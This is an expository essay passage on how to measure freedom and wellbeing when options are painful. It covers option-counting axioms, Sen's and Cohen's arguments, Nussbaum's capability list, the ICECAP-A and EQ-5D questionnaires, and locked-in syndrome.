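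Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the counting rule mainly to the first axiom. If we weaken the second to require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, then either we count options or all menus tie. If we also weaken the third, so that it covers adding options but not removing them, we can count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Menus with the same number of options tie in every version. Foster finds this hard to criticise if we know nothing about how good the options are. But once we know a person's preferences, anyone who defends the first axiom has to explain why we should ignore them.

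A measure of freedom can take preferences into account and still depend only on the number of options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning a probability to each set of preferences a person might have, then averaging the value of the best option on the menu across those preferences. This is very close to average optimal value. Foster observes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's average can reduce to counting them. The formula k/(k + 1) for POWER also depends only on a count, the number of lasting outcomes.

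### A menu on which every option hurts

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that a choice among three bad options gives a person less freedom than a choice among three good ones. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) credits Sen with starting a large literature on ranking sets of options by how much people value the options in them.

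A prisoner choosing among ten painful punishments has as many options as a diner choosing among ten dishes. Sen's objection to measuring freedom by counting options explains why the prisoner is less free, but to apply it we need to know what people prefer.

The standard method in economics values a menu by its best option. The prisoner's menu then ranks lower because even the mildest punishment is worse than dinner. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen argues that this method leaves out the value of choosing. Under it, a shopper would count as no worse off if every option disappeared except the one she was going to pick. He gives fasting as a counterexample. A person with no food can starve but can't fast, because fasting means going without food that one could eat. So Sen suggests treating "doing x when y was available" as a different option from just doing x. Similarly, a woman who declines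 an epidural and a woman whose hospital has none may be in equal pain during labour, but only the first has chosen to go without one.

Another method allows for uncertainty about what a person will want. Foster describes a ranking in which one menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, under every set of preferences the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. We can measure this freedom by counting all the options, on the menu or off it, that are no better than the menu's best option under any of those sets of preferences.

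Unlike simple counting, this approach can reflect how bad the pain is. In the earlier example, a person with ten activities and ten possible levels of pain has 100 options. Any of the activities might turn out to be her favourite, but she would always rather do the same activity with less pain.

| Her situation | Options on the menu | Effective freedom | Effective freedom if she might love pain above all |
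|---|---|---|---|
| Can choose any level of pain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never in pain | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Always a faint ache | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Always unbearable pain | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the third column, she loses nothing if she has no pain, and her loss grows as the pain gets worse. Calculating these losses doesn't require deciding how much relief from pain is worth compared with gardening, whereas designing a weighted lottery over goals does. How finely we divide the scale of pain affects the size of the losses but not their order.

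This result is fragile. The last column adds one more set of preferences, on which more pain is always better, whatever the activity, and permanent comfort and permanent agony tie again. When a ranking requires unanimity, this one set of preferences is enough to prevent comfort from ranking higher, whereas an average that gave it a probability of one in a million would barely change.

Someone therefore has to decide which preferences to leave out. Economists have proposed using only reasonable preferences, and a preference for agony above all else would presumably not qualify. But Costella reports that nobody has found a definition of "reasonable" that most of the field accepts. One proposal derives reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values, which avoids imposing a standard from outside. However, people may not know how their deeper values rank every option, and researchers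 have trouble finding out.

There is also a case for keeping value judgements out of the measure. Carter, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, warns that treating overall freedom as a matter of value makes it very hard to compare people. If two prisoners face the same ten punishments and one dreads pain more than the other, it isn't obvious that he is less free. Someone who agrees with Carter can count the punishments as options and note separately that they are all painful.

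### Arms that move well and hurt afterwards

These distinctions mattered to political philosophers because they wanted to know what a just society should make more equal. One answer was *welfare*, meaning enjoyment or satisfied preferences. Ronald Dworkin preferred *resources*, which include a person's physical and mental powers as well as money. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, G. A. Cohen (1989) described a hypothetical man whose misfortunes pose a problem for both answers.

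Cohen describes a man whose legs are paralysed and who needs an expensive wheelchair. The man can move his arms better than most people can, but afterwards the muscles hurt severely. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain. Cohen thinks that anyone who cares about equality would want to give him the medicine as well as the wheelchair, even though he can already move his arms without it.

Cohen distinguishes two ways in which an action can be hard. Writing a £500 cheque is *costly* for him but not *difficult*. Carrying someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle would be extremely difficult but not costly, because he loves that kind of challenge and has nothing else to do that day. Impossible actions are the extreme case of difficulty, and unbearable ones are the extreme case of cost. It is costly but not difficult for the man to move his arms.

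Cohen makes the man psychologically robust, so that fear of the pain that will follow doesn't leave him unable to move his arms. He can move them easily, though he often coolly decides not to when other people would move theirs.

If we gave him a goal to which pain was irrelevant, such as building a wall, he would build it as well as anyone, though an observer who saw how seldom he moved his arms might think they were weak. His score for that goal stays the same, whether we use optimal or on-policy value, as long as the later pain doesn't distract him from anything else. At most he has lost the option of moving his arms without hurting later, and losing one such option has little effect on an average over many random goals. He loses much more by his own goals, since he evidently cares enough about the pain to keep still.

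Real cases usually involve both suffering and reduced ability. Arthritis makes movement both painful and difficult, and Cohen argues that it would be strange to compensate people for the difficulty and ignore the pain. He makes the same argument about poor people in Britain who are cold in winter. The cold may stop them from doing things, but part of the reason to help with their heating bills is that being cold is unpleasant.

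### Is avoiding pain an ability?

Cohen anticipated the reply that the man does lack an ability, because he can't move his arms without pain. He accepted this description, but thought that a defender of resources who used it would still be appealing to welfare, because we have to mention the pain to explain why this ability matters.

Sen had instead proposed equalising capabilities. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as cycling or being well nourished, and a *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Cohen welcomed Sen's attention to what goods do for people, rather than only to what people own or how satisfied they are. But he objected to the word "capability", because enabling people to act is only one thing goods do for them. Food also nourishes people, and their level of nourishment is distinct from both what they do with the food and the pleasure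 they get from it.

*Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) sets out the examples behind this criticism. Babies benefit from food without exercising any capability, adults can get nourishment from a drip, and everyone benefits from living in a place without malaria. Cohen called everything that goods do for people *midfare* and complained that Sen's account was too "athletic". Pain relief fits his point well, since morphine can relieve a newborn's pain without giving the baby any power to control it.

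Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism, and that people can become freer when others bring about what they value. He also uses "functioning" more broadly than the word suggests. Crocker explains in *Functioning and Capability* that it covers any state of a person, including the joy, boredom or fear that accompanies an activity. Being free of pain is then a functioning, and the opportunity to be free of it is a capability.

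This is a good reply for someone who hasn't committed to leaving feelings out. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, agrees with Cohen that justice has to take some account of welfare, and finds his view and Sen's more alike than different. The reply is less useful to someone who wants a goal-agnostic measure. Putting "being able to have" in front of any experience, including suffering, turns it into an ability. Something else has to explain why being able to have other experiences matters more than being able to suffer.

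Begon defends a view of capabilities on which freedom requires control that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. A patient whose nurse kindly brings morphine whenever she asks therefore has less of the relevant freedom than a patient with a pump she can operate herself, even if neither is ever in pain. Begon also discusses a government eradicating malaria, which takes away the option of catching it. If capabilities cover only valuable functionings, hardly anything is lost. But Begon defends a broader version, on which people should control every aspect of their health, and concludes that the affected group should decide whether to eradicate the disease.

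By the same reasoning, a government that secretly made everyone incapable of pain would take away some of their control. Begon can accept this because the aim is to keep governments from overriding people's choices, and doesn't claim that control is all there is to a good life. But we can't use a measure built for that purpose to judge how bad the pain was.

### Nussbaum's list

Martha Nussbaum, the other main developer of the capability approach, listed ten central capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens. They include life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment. The capability for senses, imagination and thought includes being able to have pleasurable experiences and to avoid pain that brings no benefit.

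Because the list includes this item, inescapable agony is a serious loss by definition, however much the sufferer can still do. Nussbaum treats the ten capabilities as separate requirements, so having a lot of one can't make up for lacking another. A person who can do a thousand things, but only in agony, still lacks a required capability, even though the agony barely lowers her POWER.

Nussbaum's list treats pain and pleasure differently because of a value judgement. She included the ability to avoid non-beneficial pain, but not the ability to avoid pleasure, because she thinks a decent life requires the first. Deciding which pains are beneficial also takes interpretation. A runner's sore legs may count as beneficial because she wants to win, but we can't tell without knowing something about her aims. Sen openly accepts that anyone who combines different capabilities into one measure has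 to decide how much each is worth.

The value judgement is modest, since almost everyone shares it, but the list has another weakness. Consider a patient who can be either alert and in agony or comfortable and heavily sedated. She can avoid pain, and she can think and talk with her family, but she can't do both at once. If we check the capabilities one at a time, we may conclude that she lacks neither.

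Sen's own formulation deals with this case by representing a person's opportunities as a set of possible lives, each a combination of functionings. The patient's set contains no life in which they are both alert and free of pain, and the loss is obvious once we look for that combination. But we have to know which combinations to look for, and someone who didn't care about pain would have no reason to look for this one.

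### Asking about capability and asking about pain

Health economists use the ICECAP-A questionnaire to measure five capabilities in adults: feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving things, and having enjoyment and pleasure. It has no question about pain. They use another questionnaire, EQ-5D, to measure health under five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. It includes no question about enjoyment.

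We can compare them by imagining how three people would answer.

| Person | Problems on EQ-5D | Problems on ICECAP-A |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's man, if only his arms were affected | Pain | None, unless the pain spoils his enjoyment or sense of security |
| The baker who enjoys nothing but works as before | None, if she isn't anxious or depressed | Enjoyment |
| A contented woman who can move only her eyes | Mobility, self-care, usual activities | Independence, perhaps achievement |

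ICECAP-A detects the baker's loss, which measures of power miss, but only because its designers included enjoyment among its five capabilities. A monk who could enjoy himself but prefers not to would get the top score on the enjoyment question, because it is about what he *can* have.

A strong correlation between total EQ-5D and ICECAP-A scores wouldn't show that ICECAP-A detects pain. Suppose half of a group of arthritis patients have severe pain and have given up work and most of their friends, while the other half have mild pain and live as before. The first half will score lower on both questionnaires, so the totals will correlate strongly. If a drug then stops the severe pain, but the patients don't go back to work or see more of their friends, their EQ-5D scores will rise, while their ICECAP-A scores will rise only as far as they feel more secure or enjoy life more. To find out whether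 ICECAP-A detects pain, researchers need to compare people who have different levels of pain but can do the same things.

The two scales also treat death differently. EQ-5D scores reflect how the public judges states of health, with death at 0. States that people think are worse than being dead score below 0. ICECAP-A runs from no capability to full capability, so nobody can score lower than a person who can do nothing. Ordinary POWER has the same kind of floor.

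### Happy with very few abilities

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Yet some report that they are happy.

People with locked-in syndrome can still do some things. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. But he needed an assistant to recite the alphabet to him repeatedly, and he could no longer do most of what he used to do, so his attainable utility, averaged over many goals, had fallen sharply.

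Surveys may overstate how common such happiness is. Someone has to read out the questions and interpret the eye movements, and people who are very ill, isolated or in despair may be less likely to take part. Suppose half the people invited to a survey reply, and 70 per cent of those who reply are happy. The share of the whole group who are happy could then be anywhere from 35 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply is unhappy, to 85 per cent, if they are all happy. Even 35 per cent would show that a person can lose nearly all bodily ability without being miserable.

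Another doubt is whether these people have simply lowered their expectations. Sen describes a disabled person who is content because he has come to terms with his disability and takes pleasure in small things. Measures of happiness or satisfied desire then don't reflect that he can't move about freely. In Costella's example, Bob wants to be a doctor, but a new government closes the medical schools, and he comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom by his new preferences, the closure hasn't reduced it.

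How good a woman with locked-in syndrome feels doesn't depend on what made her feel that way. How much she has lost by her own goals depends on whether we use her old goals or her new ones, but her average ability to achieve many different goals is enormously reduced either way.

That loss matters even if she is happy. Cohen uses the example of Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tim needs very little to be happy, but nobody would deny him a free wheelchair for that reason. The man with the bad arms also needs a wheelchair, and it might not make him happier, just as the medicine for his arms wouldn't make them more able.
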